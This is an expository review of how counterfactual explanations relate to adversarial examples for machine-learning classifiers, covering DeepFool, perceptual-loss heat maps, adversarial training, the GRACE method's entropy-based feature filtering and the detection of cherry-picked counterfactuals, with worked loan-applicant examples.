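A photograph that scored −2.95 now scores 2.95, which the logistic function converts to a rise in the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell credit this argument to Goodfellow and colleagues, who noticed that tiny changes to every pixel can add up.

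Moving about 590 inputs from one end of the scale to the other would also raise the score by 5.9, but it would leave visible specks. The L1 distance is about 590 in both cases. The L2 distance is 1.5 for the invisible change and 24.3 for the specks, so a search for the nearest counterfactual by L2 returns the invisible change, which is a valid solution to the problem that Wachter and colleagues set.

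### When an attack and an explanation coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. One of the attacks they studied, DeepFool, moves an input straight to the decision boundary. For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, its change is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The refused loan applicant at (1, 1) has a score of −2, and w is (2, 1), so ‖w‖² = 5 and δ = (0.8, 0.4). DeepFool therefore returns (1.8, 1.4), the same point as the nearest grant by L2 distance. For a desired score of 0, the objective of Wachter and colleagues gives

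δ = −λ · f(x) · w / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

which approaches DeepFool's answer as λ grows. The two points are 0.149 apart at λ = 1 and 0.018 apart at λ = 10. (Pawelczyk and colleagues name one particular setting at which they coincide exactly, but this comes from a factor that they dropped in the algebra.) An attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises c · max(0, −2f(x′)) + ‖δ‖², and it also lands on (1.8, 1.4) for any c of at least 0.4.

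Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far apart the solutions can be. No result in their experiments exceeded these bounds, but the bounds are too loose for this to mean much. For the loan applicant at λ = 1, the bound on the distance from DeepFool's answer is 3.58, about 24 times the true distance, and the bound grows as λ rises even though the two points converge.

They then compared two methods that search the encodings of a generative model, one designed for counterfactuals and one for attacks. If both use the same generator and every feature may change, their objectives are identical. Otherwise, the two results differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the searches cover among the encodings and L limits how much the generator can stretch a distance. This bound holds for any two points that close to the same original, so it is weak evidence that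 the methods choose similar changes.

The experiments used census records, data on criminal defendants and the German credit data. For each person, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings. For neural networks on the first two datasets, the correlation between an attack and an explanation method was 0.92 to 1.00 when both used gradients or both used a generator. The correlation between a gradient method and a generator method was 0.63 to 0.74. So the type of search mattered more than whether the method was meant to attack or explain. The near-perfect match between the two generator methods is unsurprising, though, because the researchers gave them the same generator.

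The premise that the same optimisation finds both therefore holds for several common algorithms. But the experiments let every feature change, while many explanation methods limit the changes allowed. They also don't test whether the altered records received the wrong label. DeepFool's output for the loan applicant may describe a person who would repay, in which case the new label is correct.

### A classifier that never makes mistakes

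*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) distinguishes the two concepts by considering a classifier that always gives the correct label. This classifier still has counterfactuals, since a search that starts from a handwritten 3 can find a similar image that really is a 9, but it has no adversarial examples because it never mislabels an input. The two concepts must therefore differ, even if one algorithm can produce both.

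Freiesleben defines them as follows:

- A counterfactual is an x′ with the smallest possible d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An adversarial input is any x′ with d(x, x′) < ε such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) is the wrong label for x′.

Adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations mainly in that they must be misclassified. Freiesleben considers closeness to the original input a minor difference. An attacker can use any input that is close enough, and one further past the decision boundary often works better against other classifiers. In an explanation, extra distance adds irrelevant changes. If a counterfactual raises an applicant's income and changes her sex, when the higher income alone would have changed the decision, she may wrongly conclude that her sex counted against her. Freiesleben therefore objects to search methods such as CADEX, which don't guarantee the closest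 counterfactual.

Although the concepts differ, the same search tends to give explanations for loan decisions and adversarial examples for photographs. Freiesleben argues that this happens because the training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a new label is therefore likely to be somewhere the classifier has learned little about. Tables have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and changing only one or two features often leaves those relations intact.

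An input can also be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The altered record fools the bank, since the invented pets don't make her a better borrower. To an auditor, the same record is an excellent explanation, because it shows that the model's decision depends on the number of pets. So some adversarial examples do explain something, and the argument's third premise is false as a general claim.

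Misclassification is a hard criterion to apply because, as Freiesleben admits, the correct labels are often expensive or unavailable. For example, nobody knows whether a loan applicant with altered features would have repaid. Freiesleben suggests using a causal model instead, and defining an adversarial change as a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the prediction. He doubts, however, that a causal model is the right kind of description for pixels.

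A more basic problem is that misclassification doesn't account for why counterfactual explanations explain a classifier better than adversarial examples do. Suppose a network mislabels a cat as a dog, and an invisible change to the image corrects the label. The altered image is not adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, because its label is right, but it explains no more than an invisible change in the other direction would. Whether the label is correct depends on the world outside the classifier, and doesn't determine whether the change helps someone understand the classifier. Freiesleben allows for this by requiring a counterfactual *explanation* to be presented in a way that people can understand.

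### Income and the redness of a pixel

Browne and Swift argue that that understanding is the only difference. They first reject two other differences proposed by Wachter and colleagues. The first is that adversarial attacks use poor distance measures, which spread a change over many variables. But other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and a visible change to one pixel is as hard to understand as an invisible change to all of them. The second is that adversarial images don't come from the space of real images and so don't describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift reply that people have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier.

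Browne and Swift conclude that an explanation works when the altered features mean something to the person who receives it. "Your income was too low" is informative, and so is "you were the wrong race", which gives the person grounds to reject the decision. The redness of one pixel is not a reason anyone can assess, but the algorithm handles pixel values and facts about an applicant as the same kind of object. Browne and Swift think that explanations of image classifiers will have to refer to units inside the network, for example by stating that an image would have been classified as a "car" and not a "building" if a unit that detects hubcaps had been more active. Fault-lines are an attempt at something similar. Referring to units is difficult because many have no clear meaning, and one known unit responds to cats, foxes and cars.

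Freiesleben objects that researchers have built adversarial examples for tabular data, whose features do have meanings, and that Goyal and colleagues produced meaningful counterfactuals for photographs. The second example is weaker than he suggests, because Goyal and colleagues exchange the network's internal features. Still, his objection shows that the change as a whole has to be meaningful, not each input separately. Changing a bird's beak is meaningful even though the individual pixels are not. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction between meaningful changes and the imperceptible noise that attacks on undefended models tend to produce.

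When the features are meaningful, the smallest adversarial change may already serve as an explanation. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to output that change directly and presents it as an explanation. For a linear classifier, this change is proportional to the weights, so it also shows how much each feature counts. On a simple artificial dataset, FIMAP's explanations were nearly identical to LIME's for the vast majority of points. However, the method trains the network using an imitation of the classifier, and the smallest change that alters the imitation's decision may not be the smallest that alters the real one.

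*ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attacks to explain classifiers of graphs, such as networks of linked items. Many methods for explaining these classifiers only delete links. *ATEX-CF* also considers adding links, and uses an attack to find additions that would have a large effect. This assumes that other people can also learn from changes that are useful to an attacker.

### Turning invisible changes into heat maps

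Elliott and colleagues ask why the smallest change that stops a network from recognising a bird doesn't fall on the bird. Besides the adding-up of many tiny changes, they blame "exploding gradients": a small change can grow as it passes from layer to layer of a deep network. They therefore penalise changes inside the network as well as changes to the pixels. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

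M is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, and T is the target value for M, set to −2. C_l is the output of layer l, and the middle term is called a perceptual loss. Most of the tests use λ′ = 10,000 and λ = 1.

The change remains invisible, but Elliott and colleagues turned it into a heat map by averaging the squared change at each pixel over the three colours and blurring the result. They then ran several standard tests on the map. One draws a box around the highlighted area and compares it with the object's true position in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test greys out the highlighted pixels in order and records how quickly the class score falls, with a lower result being better. The insertion test restores those pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph, and a higher result is better. The last test is the pointing game.

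| Heat map | Location error | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial change, no perceptual loss | 46% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial change, perceptual loss | 43% | 0.11 | 0.62 | 85.1% |
| Best other method on each test | 44% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 88.0% |
| Difference from a blurred copy | – | 0.14 | 0.59 | – |

The perceptual loss improved every score. Without it, the adversarial change did worse on deletion and insertion than the map in the last row, which only compares the photograph with a blurred copy, without using the classifier. Leaving out the final blur gave Elliott and colleagues a better deletion score, 0.07, but lowered the insertion score to 0.54. They also used half of the photographs in the location test to choose which layers to penalise, which slightly favours their method. As a check, they scrambled the network's weights, and the highlighted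 areas moved away from the objects.

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, got a similar effect by instead limiting how much the altered image could differ from the original on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. The changes moved to the regions that matter for the classification.

These heat maps show where the image was changed but not how. Nobody can tell from the altered bird what the network would have accepted as another species. The work makes an adversarial example more useful as an explanation by turning it into a saliency map, but the map is still less specific than a counterfactual.

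### Is the smoothing honest?

In a review of 70 papers on interpretability, Hase and Shen criticise researchers who want explanations to be unaffected by tiny changes to the input. They argue that if such changes influence a model, explanations "should describe this phenomenon, not smooth it over". Otherwise an explanation becomes more believable but less true to the model. Their criticism concerns the stability of explanations, but it also applies to methods that steer a search away from faint patterns. Elliott and colleagues' penalty is designed to do this, and measuring distance with the features of robust networks, as in the search for perceptual geodesics, has the same effect.

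Fong and Vedaldi's smooth deletion masks can reasonably be defended, because "Blurring this region lowers the truck score" is true of the network even if a faint pattern would also lower the score. Smoothing limits which deletions the search considers but doesn't change how the network responds to them. A reader would be wrong only to infer that no smaller change would have the same effect. A method could prevent this mistake by also reporting the size of the smallest unrestricted change. For the invented cat classifier, the reader would then learn that changing each input by one brightness level is enough, whatever the smooth mask highlights.

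Prototype terms are harder to defend. Van Looveren and Klaise treated the 5 that the classifier labeled a 3 as a failed explanation, though it had exposed a real weakness in the classifier. Adding the prototype hid that weakness. A prototype can also suggest a dependence that doesn't exist, as with the number of children in the loan example, whereas a smooth mask only leaves something out.

How much the smoothing hides depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers disagree about that, as Freiesleben describes in a review of the main theories. According to Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial inputs occupy improbable regions that ordinary data almost never reach. If so, an explanation of an ordinary decision loses little by ignoring them. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class. In that case the faint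 pattern is part of the evidence behind correct decisions too, and a mask that shows only the robin's head misrepresents how the network recognises robins.

*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) reports considerable overlap between the fragile features that robust models learn to ignore and features that are meaningful to people. If so, a filter that removes every fragile pattern would also remove some meaningful ones.

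### Changing the classifier instead

Another response is to make the classifier itself less fragile, so that there is less to smooth over. Adversarial training does this by altering each training image in the most damaging way within a set distance ε and teaching the network to label it correctly anyway:

min over f:  average of [ max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(z), y) ]

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, search for the image within a fixed L2 distance of the original that gets the highest probability for the target class. With an ordinary network, the probability rose sharply but only fine noise appeared in the image, whereas with a robust network, visible features of the target class appeared. They call robustness necessary for visual counterfactuals that change pixels directly.

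Making a network robust to attacks lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network classified 96.2% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. With adversarial training, these figures were 90.8% and 70.4%. Their own version, which also trains the network to be unsure about unrelated images, even after an attacker has altered them, reached 93.5% and 70.5%. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* suggests one reason for the lower accuracy. Robust models are more likely to misclassify training images that have a counterfactual nearby, because they have learned to ignore the small but meaningful change that separates the two classes.

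Robustness does not guarantee a readable result either. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used two robust networks to test attacks that change groups of neighbouring pixels. Most of the results could serve as counterfactual explanations, but those from one attack looked like noise. When the target was "snail", the attacks produced different images for the two networks, as expected if each image reflects what its network has learned.

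Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, build the explanations into the training. They distinguish plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned, and they warn that a method can find plausible counterfactuals for a model that is still highly vulnerable to implausible ones. This is Hase and Shen's worry in another form. During training, their program searches for counterfactuals by gradient descent. When a search reaches the target class with enough confidence, a penalty reduces the difference between the result and real examples of that class as the model represents them. The program reuses unfinished results as adversarial examples to make the model more robust. (Freiesleben would count them as adversarial only if the model had mislabelled them.)

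Altmeyer and colleagues report that this made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and improved robustness throughout. It can also make the model less sensitive to features that people can't change, such as age. With those features held fixed, the changes needed to reach a valid counterfactual were 19% smaller on average.

Such training helps only people who can retrain the model. A robust network's reasons can't explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) suits that case better. It looks for sparse, interpretable alterations to the input and uses them both to explain a given classifier and to measure how easily its answer changes. But a classifier whose answer stays the same under all such alterations may still change it after an invisible one.

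## Choosing few and non-redundant features by entropy

A limit on the number of changed features, like the one in CADEX, doesn't stop those features from being redundant. Suppose a spam filter would have flagged an email if it had contained more exclamation marks. An explanation limited to two features might name the frequency of "!" and the frequency of "!!!", but naming both adds little because they usually rise together. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *GRACE*, argue that pairing "!" with a word such as "wonder" would be more informative. Both pairs are equally sparse, since sparsity only counts features, but the first is more redundant because knowing one of its features reveals more about the other.

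GRACE explains neural networks that classify the rows of a table. For an input x, it looks for the x′ with the smallest dist(x′, x) that meets four conditions:

- The network puts x′ in a different class from x.
- At most K features change.
- SU(X_i, X_j) ≤ γ for every two changed features i and j.
- Every value in x′ is within the feature's range and of the right type, so an age is a positive whole number.

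SU is symmetrical uncertainty, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, and γ is the highest overlap allowed.

### Measuring the overlap between two features

Entropy measures how uncertain a feature's value is. If a feature X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A feature that is 0 for half the people in a table and 1 for the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. If 75% of people have the same value, the entropy is 0.811 bits, because the value is easier to guess. If everyone has the same value, the entropy is 0.

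Mutual information is how much the entropy of X falls, on average, when someone learns the value of Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that X still has after someone learns Y. Mutual information is the same in both directions. Symmetrical uncertainty puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

SU(X, Y) = 2 · I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

Le and colleagues write "information gain" instead of mutual information, but their formula is the same.

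Suppose two yes-or-no features, X and Y, are each split evenly and agree for 75% of people. Knowing Y lets someone guess X correctly 75% of the time, which leaves 0.811 bits of entropy in X. The mutual information is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits, and SU is 2 × 0.189/(1 + 1) = 0.189. This is below the limit γ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.5, so an explanation may use both features. If one feature is an exact copy of the other, SU is 1 and the explanation may use only one of them.

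| How often the features agree | Mutual information (bits) | SU | Both allowed at γ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.189 | Yes |
| 85% | 0.390 | 0.390 | Yes |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.714 | No |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | No |

The ceiling is fairly lenient, since it allows two such features to agree up to about 89% of the time.

The SU ceiling can also miss a coarse feature that is fully determined by a more detailed one. Suppose X records income in eight equally common bands, while Y records only whether income is in the top four bands. X determines Y, so their mutual information is the whole entropy of Y, 1 bit. But X has an entropy of 3 bits, so SU is 2 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If the ceiling is 0.5 or higher, an explanation could use both features even though Y adds nothing to X. GRACE sorts continuous features into bands before it computes SU, so the band boundaries affect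 which pairs it rejects.

### From a ranked list to a sentence

GRACE works in six steps.

1. It ranks the features by how much they matter to the prediction. One version, GRACE-Gradient, uses the gradient of the score of the nearest other class. The other, GRACE-Local, takes the four training examples nearest to x from each predicted class, fits a logistic regression to them and uses its weights. With two classes that is only eight examples, which is very few for ranking the 166 features in one of the datasets.

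2. It goes down the ranking and keeps a feature only if its SU with every feature already kept is at most γ. When two features overlap too much, the higher-ranked one stays.

3. It finds the class v whose decision boundary is nearest. If C is the current class and f_c is the score of class c, then v is the class with the smallest

   |f_v(x) − f_C(x)| / ‖∇f_v(x) − ∇f_C(x)‖₂

4. It takes the first feature on the filtered list and moves it towards that boundary. Each step is the one that the DeepFool attack would take, but the program applies it only to the chosen feature. It then moves any value outside the permitted range back inside.

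5. If the class hasn't changed after 200 steps, it tries again with the first two features, then three, up to K.

6. It puts the differences between x and x′ into a template such as "had …, it would have been classified as X rather than Y". The sentence can give an exact difference, a ratio ("twice as frequent") or just a direction ("higher").

For the refused loan applicant at (1, 1), income has the larger gradient, so GRACE-Gradient tries income first. Let the score for "granted" be z/2 and the score for "refused" be −z/2. The first step raises income from 1 to 1.8, which leaves z at −0.4, and the second raises income to 2.28, where the bank grants the loan. She would read in the sentence that she needed £25,600 more, although £20,000 would have been enough. The steps overshoot because the printed formula keeps using the original input's score for the old class instead of updating it. With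 an updated score, the steps would approach an income of 2 without quite reaching it, so the program would need to add a small extra amount.

The published method handles only numerical features. In a later version of the paper, Le and colleagues added categorical features by having the network learn a vector for each category. The search changes this vector, and the program then picks the category whose vector is closest to the result.

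The quality of the sentence depends on the column names. In a sample run that Le and colleagues published with their code, the explanation for an email is that the model would have predicted "1" rather than "0" if "char_freq_%24" had been higher. That column holds the frequency of the dollar sign.

### Eleven datasets

Le and colleagues tested GRACE on 11 public datasets with 5 to 216 features. For each dataset, they trained a network with two hidden layers, explained its predictions for the test data with K = 5 and γ = 0.5, and averaged the results of ten runs. They compared GRACE with DeepFool, which changes every feature, and with NearestCT, which returns the nearest training example from another class. The table shows the average number of changed features for six of the datasets.

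| Dataset | Features | NearestCT | DeepFool | GRACE-Gradient | GRACE-Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 4.82 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| cancer95 | 9 | 5.92 | 9 | 2.66 | 2.70 |
| cancer92 | 30 | 29.97 | 30 | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| spam | 57 | 17.50 | 57 | 1.09 | 2.95 |
| musk | 166 | 147.86 | 166 | 2.85 | 3.74 |
| mfeat | 216 | 204.22 | 216 | 2.76 | 3.28 |

Across all 11 datasets, GRACE-Gradient changed 2.3 features on average and GRACE-Local changed 2.5. Both changed fewer features than the two baselines, but the baselines were easy to beat because neither tries to limit the number of features it changes. A search with an L1 penalty would have been a fairer comparison.

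GRACE's counterfactuals were less often valid. Le and colleagues call validity "fidelity" and report an average of about 0.8 for both versions, while validity was the baselines' strongest point. Allowing more features made GRACE's results valid more often but less concise. (By the printed definition, fidelity would always be 1, because the algorithm labels each altered row with whatever class the network gives it. Le and colleagues presumably counted the rows whose class changed.)

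They also measured how little the changed features overlap. The score is 1 minus the average SU between them, multiplied by fidelity. GRACE-Gradient beat DeepFool on seven of the 11 datasets. However, a counterfactual that changes one feature has no pairs that could overlap, so it gets full marks for non-redundancy with or without an entropy ceiling. On the spam data, GRACE-Gradient scored 0.95 mainly because it usually changed one feature. (The printed formula also compares each feature with itself, which would give a single change the worst possible mark, so the program must have left those comparisons out.)

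The results for cancer92, whose 30 features are measurements of cell nuclei, are hard to reconcile. GRACE-Gradient scored 0.04. If all the feature pairs it chose were within the ceiling, non-redundancy was at least 0.5, so fewer than one in ten of its searches succeeded. DeepFool scored 0.01. If it nearly always changed the class, as its high fidelity elsewhere suggests, the 30 features must be almost copies of one another by this measure. But then the ceiling should have limited GRACE to changing one or two features, and it changed 4.5 on average.

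Only one experiment isolates the entropy ceiling. Le and colleagues varied γ on two datasets and measured non-redundancy without multiplying by fidelity.

| Dataset | Version | γ = 1.0 or 0.7 | γ = 0.5 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| musk | GRACE-Gradient | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| musk | GRACE-Local | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| segment | GRACE-Gradient | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| segment | GRACE-Local | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The ceiling helped in all four cases, though by only 0.02 in one. Some improvement is almost automatic because the program filters features by SU, which the score also measures. Le and colleagues don't report how the ceiling affected fidelity in this test. Dividing the combined scores by these figures suggests that GRACE-Gradient's counterfactuals were valid for about 69% of rows on musk and 39% on segment, well below the average for all datasets.

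### One patient and two explanations

Le and colleagues also compared GRACE with LIME in two user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. Both studies used a single patient from the cancer95 data, whose case the network had classified as malignant with 88% confidence. According to the sentence GRACE generated, the diagnosis would have been benign if "bare nuclei" had been 7 points lower and "clump thickness" 9 points lower. The patient's clump thickness was only 8, so this change would make it negative, which GRACE's range limit should have prevented. LIME's explanation listed five features with an estimate of each one's contribution. LIME doesn't produce text, so Le and colleagues put the list into words themselves.

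In the rating study, 37 people gave 44 usable responses, scoring the explanations from 1 to 10. GRACE averaged 6.35 for being intuitive and friendly, compared with 4.76 for LIME. For being easy to understand, GRACE averaged 7.35 and LIME 5.52. Both differences were statistically significant, but LIME's explanation was longer, so the ratings may partly reflect length.

The other study tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants, who all had a US graduate degree, had to adjust the patient's values until the network changed its prediction. They were right in 15 of 20 responses (75%) with GRACE and 3 of 19 (16%) with LIME. The paper's abstract describes this difference of 59 percentage points as "60% more accurate", but the success rate with GRACE was nearly five times as high.

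The gap is large, but the task favoured GRACE. GRACE's sentence states a change that should alter the prediction, so participants could mostly copy it, while people who saw LIME's list had to work out a change. The 39 responses also came from only 24 people, so some answered more than once, but the significance test treats their answers as independent.

The two studies are evidence that a short counterfactual sentence is easier to act on than a list of feature contributions. Neither compared GRACE with a version that had no entropy ceiling, so they don't test whether people benefit from less redundancy.

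### Overlap in the data and use by the network

Symmetrical uncertainty (SU) is calculated from the data alone, so it would be the same for any classifier trained on those data. The approach comes from feature selection, the choice of columns to train a model on. In *Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (2003), Yu and Liu proposed a fast filter that finds relevant features and detects redundancy among them. Le and colleagues computed SU with public code for that filter. Yu and Liu later argued in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy* (2004) that checking relevance is not enough and that redundancy needs its own analysis.

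A model trained after filtering never uses the rejected columns, but GRACE filters after training, when the network may already depend on all of them.

Suppose the bank stores the applicant's salary twice, as an annual figure a₁ and a monthly figure a₂, both converted to units of £20,000 a year. Its score is

z = a₁ + a₂ + b − 5

If both columns hold the same salary a, this reduces to 2a + b − 5, as before. A pay rise of £20,000 lifts both columns from 1 to 2 and gets the applicant her loan. But the two columns have an SU of 1, so GRACE can change only one of them. If it changes only the annual figure, that figure must rise from 1 to 3. The explanation is then a pay rise of £40,000, twice what she needs, and the altered record shows an annual salary of £60,000 but monthly pay that adds up to £20,000 a year.

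Records like this can also make the network's answer less reliable. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the same problem in methods like SHAP. When these methods vary correlated features separately, the model must extrapolate to combinations with little or no training data. Le and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE ignores how features depend on each other and might produce a "pregnant man".

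Overlap between features in the data is also weak evidence of which features a model uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They explained the model with two kinds of Shapley value, the score that SHAP gives to each feature. The kind that breaks correlations between features gave body mass index no importance, but the kind that follows them gave it some, even though changing it could not alter the prediction.

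Chen and colleagues argue that the right kind of feature ranking depends on its purpose, and that a refused borrower needs one that is true to the model. They tested this on loan data by setting each applicant's most important features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking that was true to the model. GRACE combines the two approaches by ranking features by their effect on the model, then filtering them by their overlap in the data. It always keeps the top-ranked feature but may drop the next one, even if the network depends heavily on it.

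Conversely, a low SU doesn't mean that two features are separate reasons for a decision. A network might flag a card payment only if it is both large and made abroad. Size and location could be unrelated in the data, with an SU near 0, but the network would still use them as a single condition.

### What pairwise checks miss

Symmetric uncertainty (SU) compares two features at a time, so it can miss redundancy among three. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, and Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each pair has an SU of 0, so all three features pass any upper limit on SU. But any two of them determine the third, so together they contain only 2 bits of information. Financial records contain similar trios, such as income, spending and the amount saved.

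Checking larger sets directly would require much more data. Five features with ten bands each have 100,000 possible combinations, but the largest of Le and colleagues' datasets has 19,020 rows.

SU is also an average over everyone in the data. Income and credit limit may overlap heavily for most customers but not for one with a high income and an unusually low limit. For that customer, the two features give different information, and the bank may have objected to the difference between them.

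### Few changes without an entropy ceiling

An L1 penalty doesn't account for overlap between features. In the example with two salary columns, raising one column by 2 gets the same penalty as raising both by 1, because the total change is 2 either way.

Another option is to find any valid counterfactual and then remove the changes it doesn't need. *xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) provides software that does this for counterfactuals from other methods. It estimates how much each change contributes and keeps only the most important ones. On two datasets, this reduced the number of changed features by 8% to 45%. Zhu and You call most counterfactuals "highly redundant", meaning that some of the changes are unnecessary, not that the features overlap in the data.

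Restoring original values directly tests whether a change affects the model's prediction. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses this test to sort changed features into three kinds. A change is necessary if undoing it alone makes the counterfactual invalid. It is part of a sufficient set if undoing it does so only in combination with undoing others. It is spurious if undoing it never matters, as with a feature that the search altered only to make the row more plausible. SU can't make these distinctions because it doesn't involve the model.

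Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, train a network to choose which features to change. One network, F, proposes a new value for every feature, and another produces a gate g for each feature:

x′ = (1 − g) ∘ x + g ∘ F(x)

A gate of 0 keeps a feature's original value, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the new one. A penalty on open gates keeps the number of changes low, and the program rounds every gate to 0 or 1 when it produces an explanation. Across six datasets, *FlowCF* changed 29% of the numerical features. DiCE, the best of the six competing methods on this measure, changed 89%, and Wachter and colleagues' search changed all of them. But *FlowCF* changed 39% of the categorical features, compared with 15% for DiCE. *FlowCF* also never runs the real classifier when it generates an explanation, and about 6% of its counterfactuals were invalid.

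Both an L1 penalty and later pruning can leave a feature exactly unchanged, although Panagiotou and Ntoutsi state that neither does. FISTA, the optimiser that Van Looveren and Klaise use, sets small changes to exactly zero, and pruning can put back the original value.

The results for DiCE also vary widely between papers. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), it changed 1.69 features on average on a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, compared with 10.07 for Growing Spheres and 22.61 for Wachter and colleagues' search. Differences in the classifiers and search settings may account for much of the variation between papers. GRACE-Gradient changed 1.93 features on what is probably the same dataset, so DiCE can be just as sparse without an entropy ceiling.

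Other recent work treats sparsity as one requirement among several. *FCx* (2026), for example, counts the changed features but also requires the changes to be plausible and consistent with cause and effect.

### Changing related features together

*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* makes the opposite choice to GRACE. It argues that simply counting changes ignores how features depend on each other, so it makes changing related features together cheap. Its penalty is

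Σ W_ij · s(|x′_i − x_i|) · s(|x′_j − x_j|), summed over pairs of different features

The function s is 0 for an unchanged feature and approaches 1 as the change grows. One choice for the weight is

W_ij = 1 − |ρ_ij| / (largest |ρ| in the data)

where ρ_ij is the correlation between features i and j. The two salary columns have a correlation of 1, so their weight is 0 and the search can raise both at no extra cost. GRACE would forbid exactly that combination.

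The method also changed fewer features in most tests than a plain penalty on the number of changes. On the cell-nuclei data, it changed 7.5 of the 30 measurements on average, compared with 21.7 for that penalty and 28.2 for a penalty on distance alone. GRACE apparently performed poorly on this dataset, where many of the measurements are linked. Its results are not directly comparable with these, because this experiment explained only misclassified rows.

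Related features don't always change together. In one example, the method raised the predicted probability that a customer would buy insurance from 43% to 50% by changing three of 85 features. Each came from a different group of correlated features, so GRACE's limit might well have allowed the same three.

The two approaches conflict mainly because both treat the altered row as the explanation. A program could instead raise both salary columns to keep the record consistent, but tell the applicant about a single pay rise. The applicant would get a short explanation with the right amount. An auditor would still need the full list of altered columns, because it might matter that the bank counts the same salary twice.

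## Many counterfactuals for one prediction, and whether they last

The bank will lend to the applicant at (1, 1) if she reaches any point on or above the line 2a + b = 5, so she has infinitely many valid counterfactuals. The nearest is (1.8, 1.4) under L2 distance and (2, 1) under L1 distance. If her income, a, can't change, the nearest is (1, 3). All three are true of the bank's classifier, so whoever sets the distance and the limits also chooses which counterfactual she is given.

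*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with one common type of classifier. In *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) ran ten algorithms on the census record of a 26-year-old widow whose predicted income was below $50,000. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Two changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. Four changed her race. Two others, including the prototype method, changed her sex, and one of those two produced a man who had never married and whose family role was "wife". A lender that wanted to hide a model's use of race or sex could use one of the three algorithms that changed neither.

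### Picking an explanation after seeing the options

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a fixed procedure made up of the models, the search methods and a ranking of the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't at the top of that ranking.

The difficulty is that a bank can choose how to rank counterfactuals after seeing them. In the paper's example, a woman of 30 has a temporary job and earns €25,000. She would get a loan if she earned €28,000 and were a man, or if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were 31. The first counterfactual changes two features and the second changes three. But after rescaling, the second is slightly closer by L2 distance (1.025 against 1.044). A bank could look at both, pick the second, and then announce that it ranks by L2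 distance, and it would seem to have followed its own rule.

Hinns and colleagues also simulated a dishonest bank using census data. The bank ran a randomised search with ten seeds and avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to rank only by the number of changed features. An auditor with all the code would have found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and only 8 in the first 100. Detection is even harder if the auditor doesn't know the seeds. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the search that couldn't change sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted search, so a low count doesn't show that the bank is honest.

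Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. That seems right to me, as long as someone other than the bank fixes the distance, the limits and the seeds before the results are known. Shared code doesn't show the runs the bank tried and dropped.

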